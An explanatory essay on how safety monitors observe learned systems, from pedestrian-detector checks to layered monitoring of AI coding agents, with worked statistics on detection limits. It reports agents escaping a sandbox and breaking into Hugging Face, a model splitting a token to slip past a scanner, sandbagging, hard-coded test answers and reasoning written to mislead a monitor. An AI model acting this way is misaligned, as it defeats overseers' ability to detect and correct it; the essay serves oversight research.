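# How much explanation a safety monitor needs from a learned system

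## What a safety monitor is and what it can be shown

A learned system, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can tell from its code how it will handle a new input, and testing covers only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive. Engineers therefore often add a safety monitor, a second component that observes the learned system while it runs and raises an alarm or intervenes when it classifies the behaviour as unsafe. The monitor may be a few lines of code, another neural network or a person.

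Safety engineers used monitors long before machine learning. A traditional monitor on a factory robot compares two quantities from sensors, such as the braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor for a neural network has to judge something that no sensor measures, and its designer has to choose what information to give it. One option is an explanation of why the system behaved as it did. Researchers disagree about whether the monitor needs an explanation or only a warning signal.

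### Two monitors at work

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an emergency braking system in a car. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be close to useless. No safety rule can refer directly to raw camera pixels, so the car relies on a neural network to find pedestrians in the camera images. The monitor has to check that network, using its input images, its detections and perhaps the numbers it computes in between. The monitored property is the exact fact that the monitor must judge true or false, which here might be whether the detector has missed a person in the car's path. The monitor is software because no human could react in time. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning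 for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) gives the usual responses to an alarm: control passes to a less capable but safe system or to a human operator, or the machine shifts into a fail-safe mode.

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code by itself to complete a task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe the layers of monitors that OpenAI uses on its own agents. For internal coding work, an AI model first checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception and unauthorised actions. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in isolation to check them. A further layer compares the agent's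 transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. High-priority alerts typically reach security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

OpenAI tested this system on a replay of an earlier incident in which its agents had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, but a replay of one known incident is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one. Somewhat better evidence comes from a live training run in September 2026, when the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later.

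A monitor can send its alarm to the user rather than to the developer's staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

### The information available, and its price

This section orders the kinds of information a monitor can receive by how close they come to a reason for the behaviour, from farthest to nearest. The order is rough, because a network's internal numbers hold a great deal that never appears in its written text, but nobody can read them without tools.

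The operating context and past outcomes are the information farthest from the learned system's internals. They cover where the system is running, in what conditions, and how it did there before. Gurau and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues review, used a robot's earlier visits to a place to predict how well its pedestrian detector would perform there, and granted or denied the robot autonomy based on the prediction. Such records take little computing and reveal nothing about the learned system's design, which a supplier may want to keep secret. But someone has to collect them first, and none exist for a new place.

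Next, a monitor can be shown the system's inputs and outputs. For an agent, these are the instructions, the commands it runs and the files it changes. A monitor that has these but no chain of thought (the text that a language model writes while working on a task, before its answer or action) is called an action-only monitor. Such a monitor can treat the learned system as a black box. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) does this with a Renault model that inspects photographs of welds. Its monitor checks only whether each photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred, so the supplier doesn't have to reveal the model's internals. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor without access to a particular network's internals cannot easily predict where that network will fail.

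Agents can also evade a monitor by spreading an action over several steps. When a scanner blocked a long-running OpenAI model because it detected an authentication token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them at run time. A monitor that checks one action at a time can pass every step of such a sequence. To catch it, a monitor needs the record of the whole session, which means more text to store and process.

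A confidence score is a number that a network attaches to its own output. Reading it takes almost no computation, and the supplier only has to pass it on. The usual score for classifiers comes from softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs to sum to 1. Ferreira and colleagues warn that softmax is merely a normalisation and often yields overconfident predictions. Better estimates take more computation. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method, runs the network repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. Methods with provable accuracy are still too slow for a moving vehicle.

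Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally between its input and its output. A monitor that reads them needs access to the inside of the network, which a company renting a language model over the internet normally doesn't have. Suppliers have good commercial reasons not to grant that access, so they may have to run this kind of monitor themselves. The amount of computation required varies widely. Ferreira and colleagues note that the volume of numbers can be too large for some real-time applications. But a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, needs little enough computation to run first. In OpenAI's system, probes do the initial screening for most activity, though internal coding traffic skips them. They are set to tolerate false alarms, and a random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next layer.

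Whether a monitor can read a model's chain of thought depends on the supplier's policy. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which forms of AI oversight are feasible while a model runs, Anthropic can return the raw text to the caller, OpenAI releases only summaries as a deliberate safety choice, and Google's programming interface supplies a cryptographically signed token in place of the thinking. Protecting trade secrets is another reason to withhold the raw text, since a competitor could train its own model on it. The computing bill for monitoring can also be substantial, because the text is long and its reader is usually another large language model.

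A human-readable explanation is one that a person with suitable training can follow without further tools. A chain of thought may serve as one, as may a picture that highlights the parts of an image that counted most in a detection. The main drawback of such explanations is that people need time to review them. The developers who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their software agents in real time, and most never looked at the agents' reasoning on their own initiative. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes in general terms how AI laboratories monitor internal coding agents. In that description, human reviewers get through only tens of cases a week, even after software has filtered them. An explanation may also lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what produced the behaviour. A fluent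 but unfaithful explanation can lead a reviewer to dismiss a correct alarm.

### Why true performance is rarely visible

The learned system's error rate is rarely available while the system runs, though it would be the obvious thing to give a monitor. Rahman and colleagues note that developers have the correct labels in testing, but these are not available once a robot is at work. A detector's job is to determine whether the dark shape at the kerb is a person, and a component that already had the answer would make the detector redundant. For a coding agent, the answer may come late, because a harmful change to a program can go unnoticed until somebody runs it.

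A performance signal is a number that indicates how well the system is doing. It may be a real error rate, but in operation it is usually a stand-in, such as a confidence score, the agreement between two cameras, or the similarity of an input to the training data. Using any stand-in assumes that it gets worse when true performance does.

The weld monitor illustrates that assumption. Kaakai and Raffi knew from tests that the classifier's performance dropped sharply outside a certain range of brightness, so they had the monitor check brightness. LNE, a French testing body, then tried the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation. But LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the classifier had misjudged the weld. The classifier could misjudge an odd-looking weld in a sharp, well-lit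 photograph, and this test would still count the lack of an alarm as correct. Ferreira and colleagues argue more generally that a monitor should be evaluated on how well it detects wrong predictions, because some unfamiliar inputs are safe and some familiar ones are dangerous.

### Counting hits and false alarms

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". This ability depends on the monitor, the information it has and the property it must predict, so the same agent can be easy to monitor for one property and hard for another.

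To put a number on it, suppose that a monitor reviews 1,000 agent sessions, of which 20 are unsafe. (The figures are invented.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sessions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm, here 18/20 = 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, 49/980 = 0.05. The true negative rate is the share of safe cases that do not, 0.95. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here only 18/67, or about 0.27.

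Researchers who work on language models often report g-mean², the true positive rate times the true negative rate. In the example it is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0. Accuracy would overrate a monitor that never raises an alarm, which is right in 98% of these sessions.

Precision changes with the share of unsafe cases even when the monitor stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 sessions were unsafe, the same two rates would give 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, and precision would rise to 0.82. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the cases to be detected made up most of the data and random guesses could score 0.90 on a measure built from precision and recall. Precision still matters to the people who answer the alarms.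 At 67 alarms per 1,000 sessions, a team that can review tens of cases a week would quickly fall behind. G-mean² also has a limitation, because it treats both kinds of error alike. Rates of 0.95 and 0.60 give 0.57 regardless of which one applies to the unsafe cases, but the designer of a braking system would care which it was.

The counting gets harder when the monitored property is whether something influenced an answer. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt, such as a hint, and comparing runs with and without it. For any single run, nobody knows whether the model followed the hint or would have given that answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a workaround that also comes from Guan and colleagues. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 15% without. The difference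 is 45 points, and 45/60 = 0.75, so the hint accounts for at least three quarters of the hinted answers, provided that other causes produce them no more often with the hint than without it. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers then gets a true positive rate of 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, capped at 1. The method calculates the true negative rate as the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint. Bürger and colleagues leave out the true negative rate because such experiments rarely yield reliable negatives, since the hint may have influenced a run that ended in some other answer.

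### Warning signal or reasons

One side in the dispute holds that a monitor needs only a reliable warning signal. An alarm that catches nearly every missed pedestrian is useful even if nobody can say why the detector missed them, and there is no time to read a reason before the brakes go on. Extra machinery can also fail, and Ferreira and colleagues count simplicity among the key characteristics of a safety monitor because it keeps the monitor reliable. The other side replies that some behavior is dangerous because of the reason behind it. When a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and the concern, as Bürger and colleagues observe, is why it gave them. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how language models' own values shape their answers, found that monitorability was much lower for every model when the monitor had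 only the response meant for the user and not the chain of thought. This side also thinks that a number alone cannot justify an intervention to the people it affects. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, list explainable decision algorithms among the criteria they found in the safety literature, separately from monitoring during operation.

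Defenders of the plain warning signal can answer that stated reasons are unreliable. On a hard medical-diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without a chain of thought, and the chain of thought almost never mentioned it. Part of the disagreement, though, comes from monitoring for different things. A missed pedestrian is a wrong output, whereas deliberate underperformance depends on why the model produced the output.

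## Deciding what question the monitor must answer

The information a monitor needs depends on the property it checks, so the designer has to choose the property before deciding what to show the monitor. The designer usually starts with a hazard, such as a collision, and turns it into a statement that is true or false at a given moment.

### From a hazard to a monitored property

In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) consider an unmanned aircraft taxiing on a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and other software uses the estimate to steer. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line. They measure this by subtracting 5 metres from the true distance, calculated from GPS positions. At 3.2 metres from the line the result is −1.8, and at zero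 the aircraft has broken the requirement. An alarm at zero would come too late, so the monitor must forecast whether the result will reach zero within a set time that is at least as long as the system needs to react.

The same steps work for the car. The hazard is that it hits a pedestrian, and the requirement is that it brakes in time for anyone in its path. A usable property might be that a person is in the car's path, within stopping distance, and the detector's output shows nobody there. This property doesn't cover people on the pavement whom the detector misses.

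Designers must choose whether a monitor should flag errors that cause no danger. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. They criticise existing monitors for looking for wrong predictions instead of violations of the system's safety requirements. Ferreira and colleagues, by contrast, want monitors judged on how well they catch wrong predictions. The choice depends largely on who builds the monitor. The supplier of a detector may not know what the car will do with its output, in which case it can only define the monitor's task as catching wrong detections. The company that assembles the car can define the task using the car's safety requirements.

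### Outcome, process and influence

Bürger and colleagues, following Guan and colleagues, sort monitored properties into three types of question. Outcome questions are about whether the output has some property, such as being dangerous. Process questions are about what steps the model took or what topics it reasoned about. Influence questions are about why the model behaved as it did. They were writing about language models, but outcome questions apply equally well to a pedestrian detector.

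Each question needs its own kind of ground truth. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes how Guan and colleagues built a test for each. For outcomes, they label the actions or outputs independently of the monitor. For process, they take correct answers and check whether the monitor can find evidence of a valid solution path. For influence, they check whether the monitor finds evidence that a change to the input or environment, such as an added hint, affected the behaviour.

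Whether a detector has missed a pedestrian is an outcome question, so the monitor does not need to know why the miss happened. It does need more than the detector's output, because the detector reports "nobody ahead" both when the street is empty and when it has missed someone. The camera image helps if the person is visible in it. If glare has washed out that part of the picture, the image may be the same with or without the person, and the monitor needs another sensor, such as a thermal camera.

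**Cheating on a coding test** can raise an outcome question or a process question. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model programming tasks with two of the tests its code had to pass, and kept a third test hidden. One task was to remove the nested groups from a list of numbers. The model wrote code that returned the expected answers for the two known test inputs and an empty result for everything else. Whether the code does this is an outcome question that anyone can answer by reading the code. Bürger and colleagues classify cheating on coding tasks as an outcome question.

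Suppose an agent finds the official solution in a neighbouring folder and retypes it. Its code is correct and general, and an honest agent might have written the same code. Only the steps that produced the code differ, so the monitor needs the record of the agent's commands or its chain of thought. However, the chain of thought may leave out the cheating. Bürger and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has to reason in writing to understand a hard task but can hard-code answers to the tests without planning in writing.

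How specifically the designer defines the property also matters. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a chain of thought describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the monitor must determine whether the program will run out of stack memory. That depends on a coding detail that the model decides only after its reasoning, such as how it passes a large matrix between functions. A monitor for this fault therefore needs the code, although the reasoning alone may be enough to monitor broad plans.

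Whether a model is **deliberately underperforming**, or sandbagging, is an influence question. The developer wants to know whether the model would have answered better if nothing had suggested a test, which means comparing the run that took place with one that didn't. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) lists sandbagging among the properties that no single run can prove or disprove, along with whether a shared service has leaked one customer's data to another.

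For a model whose answers vary by chance, even two runs are too few. Xu shows that the number of repeats needed to detect a difference of size ε grows as 1/ε². Leaving constants aside, detecting a 10-point difference in the error rate takes about 100 runs in each condition, and a 1-point difference takes about 10,000. A designer who can't do that many runs may instead use a process question, such as whether the model worked out the right answer in its chain of thought and then gave a different one. This takes fewer runs, but it misses every model that doesn't write down the right answer.

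### The test of sufficiency

The examples all test whether a safe case and an unsafe case can give the monitor exactly the same observations. If such a pair exists, no monitor limited to those observations can tell the two cases apart, however capable it is.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states this formally. He divides all possible inputs into groups, each made up of inputs that a given observer cannot tell apart. The observer computes its verdict from what it perceives, so it must give every input in a group the same verdict. If a group contains both a safe and an unsafe input, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Adding a monitor therefore helps a set of monitors distinguish more cases only if it separates two inputs that none of the existing monitors separates. Three monitors that all read the same log may have no more information for distinguishing cases than one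 monitor has.

In the hardest pair, which comes from sandbagging, one model is weak and the other is strong but copies the weak model's answers exactly. Mahran proves that no evaluator that relies on behaviour can detect the exact copy, and harder questions don't help, because the strong model can copy those answers too. Real imitation is usually inexact and may leave traces. Even so, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), reviewers who analysed transcripts failed to detect models trained to underperform. Probes on the activations did better but also raised false alarms.

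Engineers met the same problem in machinery long ago. They can describe a machine as a discrete-event system, which is a sequence of separate events, such as a valve opening or a pump stopping, some of which are invisible from outside. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues asked when an observer of the visible events can be sure that a hidden fault has occurred, and they called a system diagnosable if this is possible. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) restates the condition: a fault is not diagnosable if two endless runs produce the same visible events and only one of them contains the fault. In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable if, however long an observer waits after a fault, some faulty run still looks exactly like a healthy one.

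Diagnosability also concerns how soon an observer can detect an error, and a safety monitor usually has little time. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguish detection immediately, within a fixed number of steps, and eventually. In one example, a system may keep giving its normal signal for any number of steps after an error before it switches permanently to another signal. The observer will eventually detect the error, but there is no fixed limit on how long that takes. Eventual detection might be enough for an audit of old agent sessions, but it would be useless for emergency braking, where the designer has to show that the observations of the safe and unsafe cases diverge while the car can still stop.

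For a discrete-event system, software can run the whole test. It takes two copies of the system's model, forces their visible events to match, and searches for a combination in which only one copy has had the fault. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) reviews algorithms that do this in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the model. But these algorithms need a complete model of states and events, and nobody has one for a city street or a large language model. In those cases, the designer has to look for troublesome pairs by hand and estimate from data how much the two groups overlap.

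### Measuring the overlap

Most observations occur in both safe and unsafe cases, only at different rates. Let P₀(x) be the probability of observation x among safe cases and P₁(x) its probability among unsafe ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no observation in common. It also equals the largest achievable difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

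*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) uses a version of this proof for detectors that try to establish where an image came from. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm with probability f(x) when it observes x. Its true positive rate is Σ f(x)P₁(x) and its false positive rate is Σ f(x)P₀(x), so the difference between them is Σ f(x)[P₁(x) − P₀(x)]. This difference is largest when f(x) is 1 wherever x is more common in unsafe cases than in safe ones, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the sum of all the positive values of P₁(x) − P₀(x), which is the total variation distance (TV). Xu states the same result in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which can be at most ½ + ½TV.

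Suppose a model takes a series of tests, again with invented figures. It gives a wrong answer in 20% of safe cases and 80% of unsafe ones. Its chain of thought contains a suspicious statement in 10% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones. Within each group, wrong answers and suspicious statements are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

| Observation | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | Unsafe minus safe |
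|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, suspicious statement | 0.02 | 0.48 | +0.46 |
| Wrong answer, no suspicious statement | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.14 |
| Right answer, suspicious statement | 0.08 | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| Right answer, no suspicious statement | 0.72 | 0.08 | −0.64 |

With the answers alone, the best difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. With the reasoning alone, it is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. With both, it is the sum of the positive entries in the last column, 0.46 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.64. The monitor reaches 0.64 by raising an alarm when either sign appears, which catches 92% of unsafe cases and flags 28% of safe ones.

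Whether the small improvement from 0.60 to 0.64 justifies reading all that text depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. If the limit is 2% of safe cases, the monitor with both kinds of information can stay within it by raising an alarm only when both signs appear, and it catches 48% of unsafe cases. With answers alone, the monitor would have to flag a random tenth of the wrong answers to stay within the limit, and it would catch 8%. The uplift from the reasoning, meaning the gain in detection at the same false positive rate, is 40 percentage points. If the operator accepts false alarms in 20% of safe cases, the best monitor catches 80% of unsafe cases with or without the reasoning, so the uplift is zero.

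So the total variation distance (TV) sets a ceiling, and a monitor can't always reach it at the false positive rate the operator wants. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives the ceiling as true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV. At a 2% false positive rate, this allows a true positive rate of 0.66, well above the 0.48 that is possible here.

If the model hides its underperformance better, so that wrong answers are equally common in both groups, the answers alone give a best difference of 0, while the reasoning still gives 0.50. This is the statistical version of the strong model that copies a weak one. A monitor that has only the answers should be rejected for this purpose without further testing.

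The assumption that the two signs are independent can badly understate how useful they are together. Suppose that, in safe and unsafe cases alike, half the chains of thought reach the right solution and half the final answers are right. Suppose also that the answer always agrees with the reasoning in safe cases and never does in unsafe ones. Each sign alone gives a difference of 0 between the groups, but a monitor that compares the two signs separates the groups perfectly.

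This arithmetic only requires the suspicious statement to turn up more often in unsafe cases, whether or not it truly explains why the model behaved as it did. *Learning to Be Monitored* also notes that a chain of thought can be useful evidence without faithfully explaining the answer. A designer who wants only an alarm can therefore require less explanation from the model than one who also wants to know the cause.

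The rates usually come from labelled tests, which may hardly cover the conditions that unsafe behaviour depends on. A low measured overlap is therefore only as reliable as the sample of unsafe cases used to measure it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when tests hardly cover those conditions, an evaluator limited to inputs and outputs can't avoid substantial error, and that access to the model's internals can overcome this limit.

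### What more information can add

An ideal monitor, which knows all the probabilities and uses them perfectly, never does worse with more information, because it can ignore the addition. The statistician David Blackwell gave the general form of this result, which is that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if someone who has the first could use it to simulate the second. A monitor that receives both answers and reasoning can discard the reasoning to simulate one that receives only answers.

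Anwar and colleagues apply this to chains of thought by comparing an ideal monitor that has the prompt and the chain of thought with one that has only the prompt. They show that the chain of thought improves accuracy by between 0 and √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the monitored property given the prompt. This measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If the reasoning adds no information about the property beyond the prompt, both I and the gain are 0.

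A monitor needs much more information for high accuracy than for moderate accuracy. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false, certainty takes 1 bit of information, while 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes at least 0.531 and 99% takes at least 0.919.

Their model assumes that the property being monitored depends only on the prompt and the output, as it does when the question is whether code contains hard-coded answers. Under this assumption, an ideal monitor that already has the prompt and the output gains nothing from the chain of thought. The assumption suits outcome questions but fails for influence questions, because the same answer can have different causes.

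A second result, the data-processing inequality, implies that an explanation computed only from what the monitor already receives adds no information about the case. Let o be the observations and e the explanation. Because e is computed from o alone, the probability of e given o is the same in safe and unsafe cases. Each difference P₁(o) − P₀(o) is therefore split among the possible explanations, and the total variation distance does not change. In the example above, if a second language model read the answers and the reasoning and wrote a careful report on each case, the best difference would still be 0.64.

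The source of an explanation therefore matters more than how well it reads. A picture that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a detection may depend on the detector's activations. It can give new information to a monitor that has only the image, but not to one that also has the activations. A model's own account of its behaviour may likewise draw on internal computation that the monitor never receives, while another model's summary of the log cannot.

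### Monitors of limited ability

The two results can fail for real monitors, which are far from ideal. An explanation that adds no information may still make existing information easier to use. Anwar and colleagues describe this with a measure of usable information, which counts only what a given class of monitors can extract. Processing the data can increase this measure, though it cannot increase ordinary mutual information. For example, ten thousand lines of code may already contain everything needed to spot the hard-coded answers, but a small language model may overlook them. One accurate sentence that points to the right function could be enough for the model to find them.

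Extra text can also mislead a monitor. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded their model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning, the model learned to write misleading reasoning. In the task about nested groups, the chain of thought described a sound general method, going through the list and skipping any nested group, but the code below it returned stored answers. The monitor judged the reasoning and found no intention to cheat. A monitor also given the code could catch the contradiction, but only if it checks the code and isn't swayed by the description. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current language-model monitors often do better with less information.

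Anwar and colleagues attribute a real monitor's shortfall to two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will output, and elicitation error is its failure to recognise the property it is checking for even when it knows the output. They expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If a model did write in a private code, a copy of that model would be the best reader because it would have no information gap.

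Xu measured how much signal real monitors fail to use. He set up a simulated service in which a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the reply contains another customer's data. He set the total variation distance exactly by choosing how often the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. At a distance of 0, nine language models scored at chance, which is the best possible. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program scored 100% and the models averaged 60.9%, with no sign that the more capable ones did better.

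In another test, Xu told the models to imagine a second run with the other customer's data changed and compare it with the first. The models still did no better than chance, and the run they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. They reached 90.0% when Xu gave them a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, but only 68.2% when they had the correct stored value and no rule.

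The models also did better when Xu told them exactly what to check, which was whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, although they received no new information about the cases. The same instruction left them at chance in the version where the observations could not separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

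## Monitoring with performance and uncertainty signals

Many monitors compute a single number from the learned system's inputs or outputs and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. These signals differ widely in how well they track the system's errors, even when they seem equally sensible.

### Confidence thresholds

To monitor a classifier by its confidence score, an engineer first runs the classifier on labelled examples from outside its training data and records each answer's score and whether it was right. The engineer then picks a threshold that keeps false alarms at a tolerable level. In operation, the monitor rejects every answer that scores below the threshold. The invented figures below are for a classifier that reads 1,000 road signs and, for simplicity, gives only three different scores.

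| Confidence score | Signs | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 679 | 21 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |

With a threshold of 0.75, the monitor catches 55 of the 116 errors, a true positive rate of 47%, and rejects 45 of the 884 right answers, a false positive rate of 5%. A threshold of 0.95 raises these rates to 82% and 23%. To catch the 21 confident errors as well, the monitor would have to reject every answer.

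A classifier is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other score. This classifier is overconfident, because the score in each row is higher than the share of right answers. One common measure of miscalibration is the average gap between the score and the share of right answers, weighted by each row's share of cases. Here it is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.049.

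The engineer can match the scores to the observed accuracy by replacing 0.99 with 0.97, 0.90 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.45. This makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold. But the scores stay in the same order, so the available combinations of true and false positive rates are the same as before, and the 21 confident errors still have the top score. The correction also fits only the conditions in which the engineer collected the examples. In fog, answers with a corrected score of 0.97 may be right far less often than 97% of the time.

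Ferreira and colleagues review several attempts to get a better score from the same outputs. One method, ODIN, rescales the outputs and slightly perturbs the input. Another replaces softmax with an "energy" score, a different function of the network's raw outputs. These methods have shown promise at detecting unusual inputs but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors. A network can also learn to withhold an answer by training the classifier and its rejection rule together, but then any change to the monitor requires retraining the whole network.

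### Disagreement between models

A monitor can also compare the learned system with a second model. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is in the road, and is wrong 10% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of inputs, so the monitor catches 90% of the learned system's errors. On another 9% of inputs, only the second model is wrong, which gives a false positive rate of 9/90, or 10%. If the two share half their errors, both are wrong on 5% of inputs, and the monitor catches only 50% of the learned system's errors.

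How many errors two models have in common depends on what they share. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks with the same training data don't necessarily learn the same features, so comparing them can reveal some errors. But if glare hides a person in an image, a second network given the same image is unlikely to help.

When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 8% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 8%, and a monitor can work this out without any labels. Agreement doesn't show that either model is right, since both may be making the same mistake.

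### Unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check whether the input resembles the learned system's training data, without using the system's answer. One such monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. After being trained on the same images as the learned system, the autoencoder rebuilds similar images well and unusual ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers have used this method in a driving simulator to detect unexpected weather before the car misbehaved.

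The usual name for this approach is out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it aims at the wrong target. For a network f, they define its scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for x. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside D_f. A perfect monitor of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm on exactly those that don't come from the same distribution as the training data. That definition doesn't mention f at all, so the monitor would behave identically for a good network and a bad one with the same training data.

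They illustrate the difference with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. It was right on 93.7% of the original test photographs. As they brightened the photographs, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. We can use these figures to calculate how well a perfect detector of brightened photographs would catch errors, given equal numbers of original and brightened photographs.

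| Network's accuracy on brightened photographs | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.4% | 76% | 46% | 20% |
| 55.2% | 88% | 37% | 45% |
| 37.9% | 91% | 29% | 62% |

At the mildest level of brightening, a detector that perfectly separated brightened photographs from ordinary ones would reject almost half of the network's right answers and still miss a quarter of its errors. All the missed errors would be on ordinary photographs. It is also unclear which photographs should count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues point out that the network still gets most of the slightly brightened ones right, and that strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be familiar.

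The approach works better for objects outside the network's classes. If a network can only output "cat" or "dog", any output for a picture of a frog is wrong, so an alarm is always justified. A pedestrian detector trained in summer is a harder case, because it may or may not recognise people in winter coats, and the fact that the coats are unfamiliar doesn't show whether it will.

Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. For each of three standard image collections, they used three sets of new objects, three kinds of image degradation and three kinds of deliberate attack. They found that high scores for detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores doesn't identify the best one for catching errors. Monitors also improved when the data that defines "normal" excluded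 images the network gets wrong.

A check for unfamiliar inputs can still be useful. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, give it a limited role in monitoring a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One monitor checks that the aircraft is within the operating conditions the network was designed for, such as a range of positions and weather. A second looks for images that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. A third looks for signs in the network's outputs or internal activity that it is wrong, which can happen even with a familiar image in approved conditions. Dario and colleagues add that some failures come from faults that leave no trace in the input.

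### Accuracy without labels

A monitor that can't identify individual errors might still estimate how often the learned system is wrong in new conditions. Without labels, it can do this only if the designer makes some assumption about those conditions.

Suppose a car company moves its pedestrian detector to a new city, where it reports "nobody ahead" for a thousand images of a blurred grey shape at the kerb. The detector is right every time if the shapes are post boxes and wrong every time if they are people crouching. The images, answers, confidence scores and agreement with other models could be identical in both cases, so any accuracy estimate computed from them would be badly wrong in at least one.

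The general form is short. Let q(x) be how often input x occurs in the new conditions and a(x) the probability that the system's answer to x is right. Then

accuracy = Σ q(x) a(x)

Unlabelled data give q(x) but not a(x). The usual solution is to take a(x) from earlier labelled tests, which assumes that it hasn't changed and that the tests covered everything that occurs in the new conditions. The unlabelled data can't show whether these assumptions hold.

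### Predicting accuracy from degraded images

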